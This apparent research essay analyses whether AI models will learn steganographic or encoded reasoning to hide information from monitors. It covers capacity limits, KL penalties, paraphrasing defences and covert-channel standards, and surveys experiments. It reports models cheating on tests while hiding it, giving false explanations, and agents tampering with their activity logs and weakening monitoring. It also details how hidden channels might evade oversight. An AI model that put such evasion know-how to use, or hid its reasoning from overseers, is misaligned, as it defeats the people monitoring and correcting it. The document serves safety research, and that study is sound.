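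Roger reached much the same conclusion in his post about training on the output of models that have been through reinforcement learning. He wrote that filtering out harmful text would not help because helpful and harmless answers could carry the code just as well. The only remedy he knew of was to exclude those models' output from the training data.

Other obstacles hinder the spread of a code. If every model develops its own arbitrary convention, the web will contain a mix of them, and a new model can benefit from one only if it can tell which system wrote which text. Gwern thought dates, sources and subject matter would give it enough clues. A reader suggested rewording collected text before training on it, which would break any code that depends on exact wording. Developers could also compare how well a model predicts the original and reworded versions, since a large difference might indicate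 that the original contained a code.

Another reader doubted that a code could be easy for a new model to learn from web pages but hard for developers to train a model to translate. Gwern agreed that if a code arose innocently, people should be able to get a translation just by asking the model. He was concerned that once developers start removing the codes they can read, the codes that remain will be the ones they can't.

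The two also disagreed about watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that let a developer recognise text from its own model. Gwern feared that training on watermarked text would give later models a ready-made code. The reader answered that the scheme only changed the random numbers that select each word. If people without the key can't distinguish marked text from unmarked text, a language model can't either, so it has nothing to learn from the watermark. This answer seems right for a cryptographically strong watermark, but Gwern's worry still applies to weaker ones.

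Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers the general question of whether models influence their successors in this way. It finds this plausible, although later stages of training may greatly weaken the effect. It also suggests that when the behaviour is well defined and easy to notice, developers can reverse the influence fairly easily by creating training data that counteracts it. A hidden code is hard to notice, so this applies only after somebody has found it.

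### Two routes to a hidden channel

Ray's process and Gwern's multiplication example both describe a code that arises by accident, without anyone hiding anything. This can be called the accidental route. Gwern says the user wanted a correct answer and got one, and could still ask the model to show its working.

In the evasive route, a monitor penalises something it reads, and training then favours any way of hiding it while keeping its benefit. Roger's post also mentions that if feedback depends on the chain of thought and some forbidden information is useful, a model gets more reward by using the information where the overseer does not see it. Gwern imagined a credit-scoring model whose written reasoning never refers to race, while its hidden reasoning infers race from postcodes and shopping habits to produce a more accurate score. The loan-application experiment later tested a small version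 of this, with nationality in place of race.

An AI system has no reason to hide messages deliberately if it expects no one to read them, just as prisoners without a warden would write their escape plan down openly. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* (2025) lists surveillance among the components of a steganographic system, since without it "the channel can be overt". The lack of a monitor can therefore support only the accidental route, and the claim that AI systems will hide messages because no one can see the channel conflates the two routes. A model that expects someone to read its logs later is a partial exception, but it is effectively being monitored.

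*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) reports training experiments in which a model rewarded only for task performance carried out an undesired action and stated its intentions openly. When training also put pressure on the chain of thought, the model still carried out the action but hid its reasoning.

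The two routes lead to different predictions:

| | Accidental route | Evasive route |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Hidden content improves the score | Training penalises what a monitor reads |
| Where codes should appear | Wherever plain wording is costly, with or without a monitor | Where the penalty applies |
| What they should carry | Intermediate results that help with the task | Whatever draws the penalty |
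| What should weaken them | More room to work openly | Removing the penalty |
| Effect of training against a better monitor | No particular effect, unless it removes the code by chance | A shift to codes that the new monitor misses |

The two routes also justify different senses of "default". If the accidental route were common, steganography would be a default in the full sense, because ordinary training would produce it even if developers left the chain of thought alone. The evasive route supports only the conditional claim that models will tend to hide their reasoning if developers train them against a monitor that reads it. That condition could still hold in a good deal of real training. Skaf and colleagues note that developers have various incentives to put such pressure on chains of thought, for instance to suit users' preferences. But developers can avoid this route by choosing not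 to apply that pressure.

Gwern believed that one route would lead to the other, because a model that had learned to encode its working for innocent reasons could later use that skill for forbidden purposes, such as answering requests that its safeguards should block. This is possible, but it assumes that the skill would transfer. Schulz and colleagues compared how hard the skills are to learn, but did not test whether a code learned for one purpose carries over to another.

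Schulz and colleagues report that, almost four years after Gwern's comment, nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over what they write there, or the skill is hard to learn. The first explanation fits the evasive route, which requires such pressure, so the absence of known cases is compatible with that route. The absence is stronger evidence against the accidental route, which needs no such pressure and could have produced a code during years of large-scale reinforcement learning.

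Gwern anticipated this objection by asking how anyone would know whether models used hidden codes. He suggested that if they did, they would cheat on benchmarks, improve at multi-step problems with each generation, and give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, and he observed that all of this was already happening. But each of these has a simpler explanation and would be expected even if the models used no code.

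## What limits a hidden channel from outside

The argument that AI systems adopt steganography by default is strongest if nothing outside the model limits a hidden channel. An outside limit is anything other than the model's own aims and abilities that prevents such a channel, caps it, discourages its use, or only slows it down. There are at least four possible limits: the amount of room in the text, the penalty that many training methods impose for straying from an earlier version of the model, the need for a reader who knows the code, and the measures that developers add on purpose.

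### How much a text can hold

A sentence with k equally natural wordings can carry at most log₂ k bits. With four wordings, that is 2 bits, so ten such sentences carry

10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits,

which is enough to pick out one of about a million messages.

Wordings are rarely equally natural, however. If people would normally choose one of the four 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.4 per sentence, and ten sentences hold about 14 bits. A sender could still fit in 20 bits by using the rare wordings as often as the common one, but a monitor could then measure how odd the text had become. A sender with only a rough idea of what innocent text looks like can safely hide even less, because the safe amount grows only with the square root of the text's length, a result called the square root law.

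*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) estimates the entropy of whole answers from the chat model Llama 2. Answers to maths questions averaged 521 bits in about 800 characters, and answers to general instructions averaged 783 bits in about 1,270, both a little over 600 bits per thousand characters. A hidden channel can use only part of this entropy, because much of it comes from choices about what to say, such as which example to give, and varying those choices changes the content of the answer.

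Some calculations require a hidden channel to carry very little information. Schulz and colleagues used one task with nine steps and one yes-or-no state to remember at each. That is nine bits, few enough to fit in five sentences with four possible wordings each, and their model learned to carry them. The same model failed to learn hidden reasoning reliably on another task, but probably not because the channel was too small, since it could hide ready-made messages there almost perfectly.

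Arithmetic needs more bits. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand produces three partial products, each no larger than 9 × 999 = 8,991. Each takes about 13 bits to record, so all three take about 39 bits, or twenty sentences at 2 bits each. A maths answer that used all 521 bits of its entropy could hold the partial products of thirteen such multiplications.

Limited capacity therefore slows hidden reasoning but doesn't prevent it. Hiding a four-digit partial product takes about seven sentences, so a model can hide little of a calculation in a short reply but a good deal in many pages of reasoning.

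### What it costs to depart from a reference model

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards strange text that happens to score well. To prevent this, many developers keep a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training, and penalise the new model for departing from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard form:

reward = score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

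The number β sets how heavily the divergence counts.

In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, A. Ray suggested that the KL divergence penalty would push hidden information into the null space of language, where the penalty would not apply. A commenter objected that it applies there too, because KL divergence depends on the probability of each token.

Suppose that the reference model, when it mentions hunger, writes "My stomach is grumbling" half the time and "I could use a snack" the other half. The new model lets a hidden fact decide, and writes the first phrase if the fact is true and the second if it is false. In any one context the fact is either true or false, so the new model gives one phrase a probability of 1 and the other 0. The divergence in that context is

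1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats.

(A nat is the same measure with natural logarithms, which training software normally uses.)

If the fact is true half the time, anyone who collects thousands of these texts will find the two phrases in equal numbers, as they would in the reference model's texts. The divergence of the overall mix is zero. But the training software has both models' probabilities in each context and compares those, so it penalizes the model for the full bit every time.

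*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning (2019)* uses the general rule behind this example. If a reference makes its choices without regard to the situation, the average divergence from it is at least the mutual information between situation and choice, which is the number of bits that the choice reveals about the situation. Only the best such reference reaches this minimum. So hiding a 20-bit message requires at least 20 bits of divergence, however the model spreads the message over the text.

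The rule has an exception, which matters for codes that develop from accidental patterns. A real reference model receives the same prompt as the new model, so its wording may already depend slightly on the hidden fact. If the reference model already picks the phrase that signals the fact 80% of the time, a new model that always picks it diverges from the reference model by only log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32 bits.

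Whether the penalty deters a model from hiding information depends on β and on how much the information increases its expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.01 per nat, the penalty for one hidden bit is about 0.007 points, so the model gains if that bit raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.7 percentage points. Twenty hidden bits carry a penalty of about 0.14 points and must raise that chance by more than 14 percentage points.

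Weak codes incur disproportionately small penalties. A model that chooses the phrase matching the fact 60% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.03 bits, compared with 1 bit if it always chooses that phrase. When the bias is small, the penalty grows roughly with its square, while the benefit to a reader who already responds to the wording grows in proportion to the bias. With such a reader, some small bias therefore always brings more benefit than penalty. If no reader responds to the wording yet, the bias incurs a small penalty and brings no benefit, which makes it harder for a code to start.

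The penalty can even favour hiding a fact over stating it openly. If the reference model would state the fact openly only one time in eight, doing so incurs a penalty of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while the hidden version incurs 1 bit. This arithmetic underlies Ray's suggestion that familiar wording might incur the smaller penalty. If the reference model would normally state the fact openly, doing so incurs almost no penalty, and hiding it has no advantage.

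Developers don't always penalize a model for departing from the reference model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, citing evidence that models can perform better without it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the penalty as a key ingredient in large-scale training of reasoning models, but adds that a common version treats each token separately. That version doesn't count later departures against the early word that led to them.

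*Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. If a code had developed before a reset, the new reference model would use it too, and the penalty would no longer discourage it.

#### Whether anyone could notice the extra divergence

Ray accepted that any change in the probabilities changes the KL divergence, but argued that this would not expose a code. Hiding information adds the least divergence where the reference model is already uncertain between many options, so training would tend to push it there. A model also has to depart from its reference to get better at its task. Ray expected the divergence from hidden information to be hard to distinguish from the divergence from ordinary learning.

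The commenter expected training to put the information in the text's ideas rather than in odd changes to its grammar. Language models learn near-perfect grammar quickly but are slow to learn coherent ideas, so their habits of grammar are much stronger and should be harder to change. The commenter proposed comparing the two models' predictions token by token to see whether they disagree about ideas relevant to the task or about punctuation and synonyms. Developers could also increase the penalty on punctuation, synonyms and common function words.

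Ray found the extra penalty interesting but doubted that the comparison would settle anything. Training changes all of a model's predictions to some degree, so there will always be some disagreement over grammar and wording. A monitor would still have to work out whether any of it carried a message. Ray concluded that experiments would answer these questions better than argument.

Ray is right that a single figure for divergence can't separate a hidden bit from a bit of learning, so a developer who sees it rise learns very little. A token-by-token comparison is more useful because it shows where to look. Unexplained shifts in the choice between synonyms would justify testing whether those choices affect the model's later answers. But if the commenter is right that it is easier to hide a code in ideas than in wording, the code may be in the same tokens that change when the model gets better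 at its task.

### Who can read the code

A code is useless without a reader who knows it, as computer security specialists recognised long before language models. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that exploiting a covert channel may take two malicious programs, one to send the secret data and another to reconstruct it.

The need for a reader hardly limits encoded reasoning, because the same network writes the chain of thought and reads it. When Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using strings that normally carried information critical to the task, the model could adopt substitutes without having to agree on them with anyone else.

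Separately trained models with no agreed code are in a much worse position. Suppose two such models both use the four wordings of a sentence to carry 2 bits. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the wordings to the four possible messages, and a reader who picks the wrong one will usually get the wrong message. The models would also have to use the same sentences to carry the code. Their choices might match if each model used the most obvious convention, such as alphabetical order, but a monitor can try the obvious conventions too.

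Models from different developers may lack a shared rule for hiding messages, but they can apply one if they are given it. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested messages that depend on the kind of reasoning in each step of a chain of thought, not on its wording. When they replaced the receiving model with one from a different developer and told it what to look for, it generally recovered the messages about as well as the original receiver, and sometimes better. Other differences between models therefore offer little protection once the models share a rule.

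Copies of one model fall somewhere in between. They have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a code learned in training is available to all of them. If training has not produced a code, the copies have to invent one independently. A post accompanying the 2023 paper *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* points out that the sender and the receiver might be working in radically different contexts, with different constraints and different knowledge of the monitor's countermeasures. That could make it hard for them to settle on the same scheme.

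Developers can exploit this difficulty. In a comment on Ray's post, a reader called Hoagy suggested building a reasoning system from several models that are trained separately but have to respond to each other's thoughts. That would make a shared code harder to develop, though models that work together for long enough during training could still learn each other's habits and develop one.

Of the outside limits on a hidden channel, the need for a reader who can decode it comes closest to ruling the channel out. Two models with no shared rule, no common history and no chance to agree on anything can't communicate in code except by luck. Few of the cases that worry developers are like this. Most involve a model reading its own text or copies of the same model reading each other's.

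### Rewording and fixed formats

Developers can also reduce a channel's capacity by having a second model, the paraphraser, rewrite each message before anyone else reads it. If the paraphraser chooses at random between "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack", the first model's choice between them is lost and the sentence's capacity falls to zero.

An imperfect paraphraser leaves the hidden channel some capacity. If a paraphrased sentence matches the original choice 60% of the time, it still carries about 0.03 bits. With the noisy-channel coding Lampson described, this allows at best one reliable bit for every 34 sentences.

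Roger and Greenblatt measured how well paraphrasing removed hidden messages, using 2023 models. They wrote their own hiding schemes rather than waiting for a model to develop one. These schemes were programs that could call language models as often as necessary, and the researchers assumed they would be at least as good as anything a model could do unaided. Each scheme had to answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. In most tests, GPT-4, a stronger model, had written the original answer.

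Some schemes hid several bits per answer without visibly harming its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters, which is well under 1% of the entropy measured in Llama 2's answers. It worked best when the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. In the main tests, only the schemes that most damaged the quality of the answers still got more than 1 bit through.

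A low average capacity can hide occasional large leaks. Two of the schemes used 30-bit messages, and Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the whole message survived, so an average of 2 bits means roughly one answer in fifteen delivered all 30. A sender who can try many times may not mind losing most messages.

Paraphrasing also had drawbacks. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's answers, they kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage on maths problems but scored 8% lower on general instructions. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing added only about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4, but it increased the delay by about 50%.

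The paraphraser must be a model that developers trust not to preserve the code, which in this approach means a weaker model. A weaker model may be unable to replace some of the original's choices. It might detect that an unusual example could carry a message, yet be unable to write a good answer around a different example. In a computer program, it might be unable to determine whether it can safely swap two instructions. Roger and Greenblatt suggested penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, for instance by requiring standard examples and strict coding conventions.

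They also expected paraphrasing to work better on complete messages than on a short chain of thought. For the model to read the paraphrase instead of its own words, developers have to interrupt it and reword what it has written so far, and it is difficult to paraphrase a few words at a time. With a long chain of thought, developers can split the text into sections and paraphrase each one before the model writes the next.

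Zhou and May have since shown that 2 bits per answer is not a general ceiling. A good paraphraser preserves the steps of an argument, so it tends to preserve messages that depend on the type of step. The chains of thought in their study carried 4 to 6 bits on average. After ordinary paraphrasing, receivers recovered the entire message 89–99% of the time on science questions and 30–86% on maths problems, depending on the model. When Zhou and May told the paraphraser which kind of reasoning to remove, recovery on the science questions fell to 20–41% for the three models they tested. They did not check whether a monitor would have noticed the messages, and neither team trained a paraphraser specifically to remove hidden messages.

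These results support the commenter who expected ideas to carry hidden messages better than wording. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and schemes differ. Both show that a paraphraser removes the variation it classifies as irrelevant, so how well it works depends on how accurately it identifies irrelevant variation.

A fixed format limits a hidden channel by leaving the model little to vary. If a model may reply only by filling in three fields, each with four options, there are 64 possible replies and no reply can carry more than log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Lampson's restricted bill worked the same way. Unlike a paraphraser's success rate, this cap holds however clever the sender is, but it covers only the contents of the reply and not, for example, its timing.

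Many useful answers, however, don't fit a fixed format. A developer could even forbid the chain of thought altogether, but when Zhou and May asked models for only the final answer, accuracy fell by 20–33 percentage points on science questions and 28–43 on maths problems. Fixed formats are more practical where one program passes a decision to another, as in Lampson's example, than where a model has to reason through a problem.

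### Bandwidth ratings in computer security

Designers of secure computers faced the same trade-off decades ago and decided to tolerate slow channels. The US Department of Defense (1985) set out its position in its criteria for trusted computer systems. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, rates channels by bandwidth, the number of bits they can carry per second:

| Maximum bandwidth | Guidance |
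|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High"; incompatible with calling a system secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit the channel's use, wherever possible |

The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It made little sense to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a terminal could display them. The lower figures took into account that slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too.

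*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes three ways to handle a known channel: eliminate it, reduce its bandwidth, or record its use to deter people from exploiting it. One way to reduce bandwidth is to give programs less precise timing information, which makes it harder to signal through delays. This reduced one system's performance by only 5–6%. Auditors generally cannot tell from the records what was leaked, or even whether it was real information or noise, because a user can encrypt data before leaking it. This limit applies equally to language models.

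Gligor also criticised the thresholds of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, which did not rest on any specific policy, and argued that the right limit depends on what an attacker wants to steal. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable in a system that processes 10,000 satellite images. Each image contains about 2 million bits, so in an hour the channel could leak about 18 of them, less than 0.2% of the total. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a 64-bit encryption key in under eleven minutes. If the key stays in use for eight hours, the limit should be nearer 0.002 bits per second.

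By these standards, paraphrased text is a borderline case. Suppose a model writes 400 characters a second. Its unaltered text has a little over 600 bits of entropy per thousand characters, so it can carry at most about 250 bits per second, which is high under the guideline. Roger and Greenblatt found 3 bits per thousand characters after paraphrasing, which gives 1.2 bits per second, slightly above the guideline's acceptable level for most settings. A thousand copies running at once would multiply both rates by a thousand.

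Like Gligor, *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* starts from the harm. If a thousand characters can hide at most 2 bits, and a model can read no more than 100,000 characters at once, it can receive at most 200 hidden bits at a time. That is too few to explain a complicated flaw in an operating system, so this limit would block attacks that require passing on such an explanation. To find a safe limit for a particular threat, developers could train models to carry out the dangerous task while communicating as few bits as possible, and see how many they need.

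For some threats, no rate above zero is safe. A single bit is enough to reveal a diagnosis, and it might be enough to tell many copies of a model to act together. But an unreliable channel is still risky for the sender, because a copy that misreads the signal and acts alone could expose the others.

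## What tests of trained models have found

An AI system's default behaviour is what it does when nobody asks it to hide anything, and most published tests measure something else. In some, researchers ask a model to hide information to see whether it can. In others, they penalise what a model writes during training to see how it behaves under pressure. Evidence about default behaviour has to come from models in ordinary training and use.

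Tests of whether a model can hide a message on request are limited evidence of what it will do in other settings. A model that passes may never hide messages unasked, and one that fails might still learn to if training rewarded it.

### Hiding a message on request

Hidden reasoning requires a model to work out an intermediate result and hide it in text about something else. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested the second skill alone, then both together.

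In the first test, Karpov gave 34 models from six families, including Claude, GPT and Grok, a sequence of numbers to hide. Each model also got a simple scheme for representing digits and an ordinary question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. It had to write a coherent answer that encoded one digit in each sentence. The numbers increased in equal steps, so the only calculation needed was counting.

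Claude Opus 4.5 did best. When hiding four digits, it got 92% of the digits right on average and the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. Random guessing would get the whole sequence right about once in 100,000 attempts. With sixteen digits, it got 29% of them right and never the whole sequence. Grok Code Fast, the best model at that length, hid the whole sequence in 4% of trials. Many models scored near zero at every length.

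When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 hid eight-digit sequences perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds. Eight single digits that rise in equal steps can only run from 0 to 7, from 1 to 8 or from 2 to 9. Choosing among three sequences takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, while eight unrelated digits would take

8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 26.6 bits.

The perfect score shows that Opus 4.5 could control its wording precisely over eight sentences, but not that it could hide an arbitrary eight-digit number.

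Models that could use the scheme usually got their hidden digits past a capable monitor that hadn't been told about it. Karpov used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor and showed it only the question and the answer. It caught about 1% of Opus 4.5's single-digit answers, and never more than about 12% for any of the three leading models Karpov tested this way.

Newer models were often better at this. Average accuracy over all lengths rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 9% for Claude Haiku 3 to 20% for Haiku 4.5. Among the GPT models, however, GPT-4.1 scored higher than the later GPT-5 models, which refused more often. GPT-5.2 typically refused the hidden encoding and then answered the ordinary question, yet in 6 of 644 trials its answer still contained part of the hidden sequence. Claude Opus 4.7 refused during the preliminary checks and returned empty responses. Because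 the test depends on models agreeing to the request, a low score can reflect refusal rather than inability.

### Reasoning and hiding at the same time

In Karpov's second test, five models had to solve a puzzle secretly while answering an unrelated question. The puzzles were arithmetic expressions, long additions, equations and mazes. Karpov adjusted the difficulty so that each model solved about nine in ten puzzles when it wrote out its working and about three in ten when it answered immediately. Karpov then kept only the puzzles that the model solved with written working and failed without it, because hidden working should help with those.

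The model might still solve such a puzzle without using the code, because writing even filler text gives it more computation before it answers. To control for this, Karpov also had each model write 400 full stops before answering. A hidden solution counted as a success only if the answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same puzzle both when it answered immediately and when it wrote full stops first.

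The success rate was at most 11% for every pairing of model and puzzle type, and zero for most of them. The full stops helped more than the code did:

| Model | Puzzles on which only hidden reasoning succeeded | Puzzles on which only full stops succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

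Altogether, full stops did better on 211 puzzles and hidden reasoning on 25. The comparison somewhat favours the full stops, because a row of 400 full stops only had to lead to the right answer, while the hidden reasoning also had to escape the monitor. But escaping the monitor was the purpose of the exercise, and the models seldom managed it while solving the puzzle. Some ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. Others refused, used the code but got the answer wrong, or wrote text that looked coded but contained no message.

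One possible explanation was that the models struggled to remember the scheme's table of digits. Karpov repeated the two arithmetic tasks without the table, and full stops still did better, by 53 puzzles to 14.

The full stops carry no message, but they let models solve problems the models had failed when answering immediately. This bears on whether models adopt steganography by default, because it may be easier for a model under pressure to conceal its working to leave that working unwritten than to encode it.

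Karpov's test may understate how well models can hide their reasoning, because it relied on prompting, used a scheme that Karpov chose, and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Reinforcement learning might find an encoding that suits a particular model better. Schulz and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can teach hidden reasoning, though slowly.

Earlier studies found the same gap between the two skills. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that models could not slip even short messages past a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could when they had a private scratchpad and were allowed to agree on an encoding scheme. The models showed some ability to use encoded reasoning on simple tasks but could rarely hide that reasoning inside another task. Karpov reads the paper's maze experiments as evidence against the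 ability to reason steganographically.

### Reasoning in ciphers

A cipher doesn't have to look like ordinary text, so it should be easier to reason in than a steganographic code. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to work through maths problems in each of 28 ciphers, then measured how many problems the models got right.

The models reasoned well in ciphers that are common on the internet, but their accuracy could fall sharply in rarer ones, even when they could easily translate the same cipher into English. How well a model reasoned in a cipher depended on how often the cipher appeared in its training text, and extra fine-tuning improved this reasoning only slowly.

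A model that can read a code can't necessarily reason in it. This is evidence against the idea that a capable model could simply switch to a private language to hide its reasoning. It is weaker evidence against codes that develop from ordinary wording during training, because giving a few words new meanings changes the text much less than a cipher that transforms every letter.

Karpov, Emmons and colleagues (2025) used an automated search for effective prompts but could not get models to evade monitors by encoding their reasoning. The testing organisation METR found that newly invented languages and clipped "caveman" English also did little to help models evade monitors.

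### What models learn when training penalises their reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), from OpenAI, describes the best-known experiment on penalizing a model's reasoning. The researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by getting around the tests of its code. With no penalty on its reasoning, the model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat. The researchers then added a monitor that read the chain of thought and lowered the reward when it found such a plan. This stopped some of the cheating, but the model still cheated in many attempts, without mentioning it.

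Baker and colleagues called the result obfuscated reward hacking, and Karpov calls it gaslighting because the model gave false explanations for what it did. The model did not need to write "let's cheat" before cheating, so leaving those words out did not stop it from cheating.

Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using strings it needed to solve a task. The model replaced them with substitutes and solved the task in the same way. When the penalised strings all belonged to one category, the model also replaced members of that category that did not appear in training. This suggests that it had learned a general encoding rule, not just a list of substitutions.

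Together, the two experiments suggest that a penalty will produce a code when it falls on information that a later step needs. Dropping that information would hurt the model's performance, so the model has to pass it on in another form. In the loan-application experiment, for example, the final decision depended on a nationality that the summary could not name. If the penalty falls on words the model can do without, the model can drop them or give a false explanation.

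Skaf and colleagues call their result steganography. Karpov calls it ciphered reasoning, because the symbols are legible but their meaning has shifted, and questioning the model can reveal the shift. Karpov's label fits better when the substitutes look out of place, but penalising those could push a model towards substitutes that fit their context.

Several attempts to produce hidden reasoning through training failed or produced something simpler. Karpov lists the following results:

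- In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025), Anthropic prompted and fine-tuned models against a monitor, and mostly got false explanations.
- Fabien Roger trained the small model Qwen-1.5B with a penalty on legible reasoning, and it did not learn to reason in a cipher.
- McCarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on coin-flip and arithmetic tasks, and the model learned to use synonyms for the operations, which is a simple cipher.
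- Emmons and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model evade its monitor, but the model did so without any code.

Many of these failures involved small models or models from 2025 and earlier. The failures show that penalties don't reliably lead to steganography, but they are weak evidence about today's largest models, which are more skilled.

Mathew and colleagues (2024) had already found that OpenAI's o1 similarly tended to use the simpler method. When it colluded, it usually did so in loaded but readable language, although it could pass hidden messages of up to about 4.6 bits when asked to.

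OpenAI has also applied this kind of pressure by accident, by grading some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated whether this had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

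This evidence is useful because it comes from a developer's real training, not from a task that researchers designed to tempt a model. It suggests that limited pressure need not have much effect. However, a test of monitorability is better at finding missing information than extra information. The score falls if a model stops mentioning its misbehaviour, but it might not change if the model adds a code to reasoning that is otherwise informative.

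### What models do when nobody asks

Evidence about unprompted steganography is scarce, and almost all of it is negative. In 2023, Roger tried and failed to teach models to hide even one bit, which made it seem unlikely that they would learn to do so unaided. Later successes by Schulz and colleagues and by Skaf and colleagues show that this failure reflected the training setup more than a fixed limit, but neither success was unprompted. Tests that reworded models' reasoning have found no sign that the models relied on hidden content. Karpov considers this weak evidence against steganography, and Schulz and colleagues knew of no case of it in a production model.

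Karpov cites one report from outside the laboratory, Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), as documenting AI systems that attempted steganographic communication. These attempts failed as steganography because a person noticed them, and they don't establish that another system received a message. They do show that the idea can appear in a chatbot's output without a researcher suggesting it.

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of agents developed shared, private meanings for ordinary messages by repeatedly playing a game that rewarded them jointly. This happened even when the instructions told them to keep the information confidential.

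Models have also tried to escape oversight in cruder ways. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's latest findings, describes several cases that developers disclosed. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken monitoring of the company's internal work. In these cases the model's reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that the model had successfully altered its reasoning text.

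Other models showed signs of recognizing that they might be tested or monitored. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

The models in these cases recognise oversight and sometimes act against it, which is part of what the evasive route to steganography requires, but they don't use a code. An agent that plainly describes its plan to edit the logs isn't using its chain of thought to conceal anything, and an agent that writes less is withholding information rather than disguising it. Researchers find the attempts that models describe openly more easily than any that models hide, so the known cases are a biased sample. But if current models could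 hide such plans well and tended to do so, it would be odd for them to leave so many in plain English.

### How well models control their wording

A model that deliberately hides a message in its reasoning has to choose its words to fit the message. In March 2026, researchers working with OpenAI published a test of this skill, which they call controllability, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters, avoid a certain word, or add a given word to every sentence.

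*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested thirteen models on instructions about how to write their reasoning, and compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. One example asks for reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of that sort 5% of the time. The models understood the instructions, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking them before continuing to do so.

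Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised scores, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. Larger models did somewhat better, but all models did worse the longer they reasoned. This decline is reassuring about deliberate hiding, because a hidden chain of thought would be most valuable on long, difficult tasks.

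OpenAI acknowledges that it uses instruction following as a proxy for whether a model with harmful aims could shape its reasoning to pursue them. A model might ignore a user's request to control its wording but still do so for its own purposes. It might also be good at kinds of control that the test doesn't cover.

Controllability concerns what a model can do deliberately, on instruction. If training produced a steganographic code by accident, the code would be part of how the model normally writes, and the model could use it without deliberate control. Low controllability scores are therefore evidence against planned concealment but provide little evidence about accidental steganography.

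High scores wouldn't establish steganography either. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) gives an example in which a model had to insert "meow" between the words of its reasoning. After some fine-tuning, the model did so but no longer reasoned coherently. A steganographic chain of thought requires a model to control its wording while still reasoning coherently.

#### How easily control improves

Nishimura-Gasparian tested whether poor control was a stable property of reasoning models by fine-tuning four open models on examples of reasoning that followed one set of instructions, then testing them on instructions from OpenAI's collection. After only 240 examples, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One instruction was similar in both sets, but removing it reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

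So little training is unlikely to have taught the models a new skill. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks it more likely brought out an ability they already had, and suggests that a developer could do the same by accident. But developers are unlikely to train models directly for this kind of control, the models still failed more than nine times in ten, and Nishimura-Gasparian did not show that the extra control made them harder to monitor.

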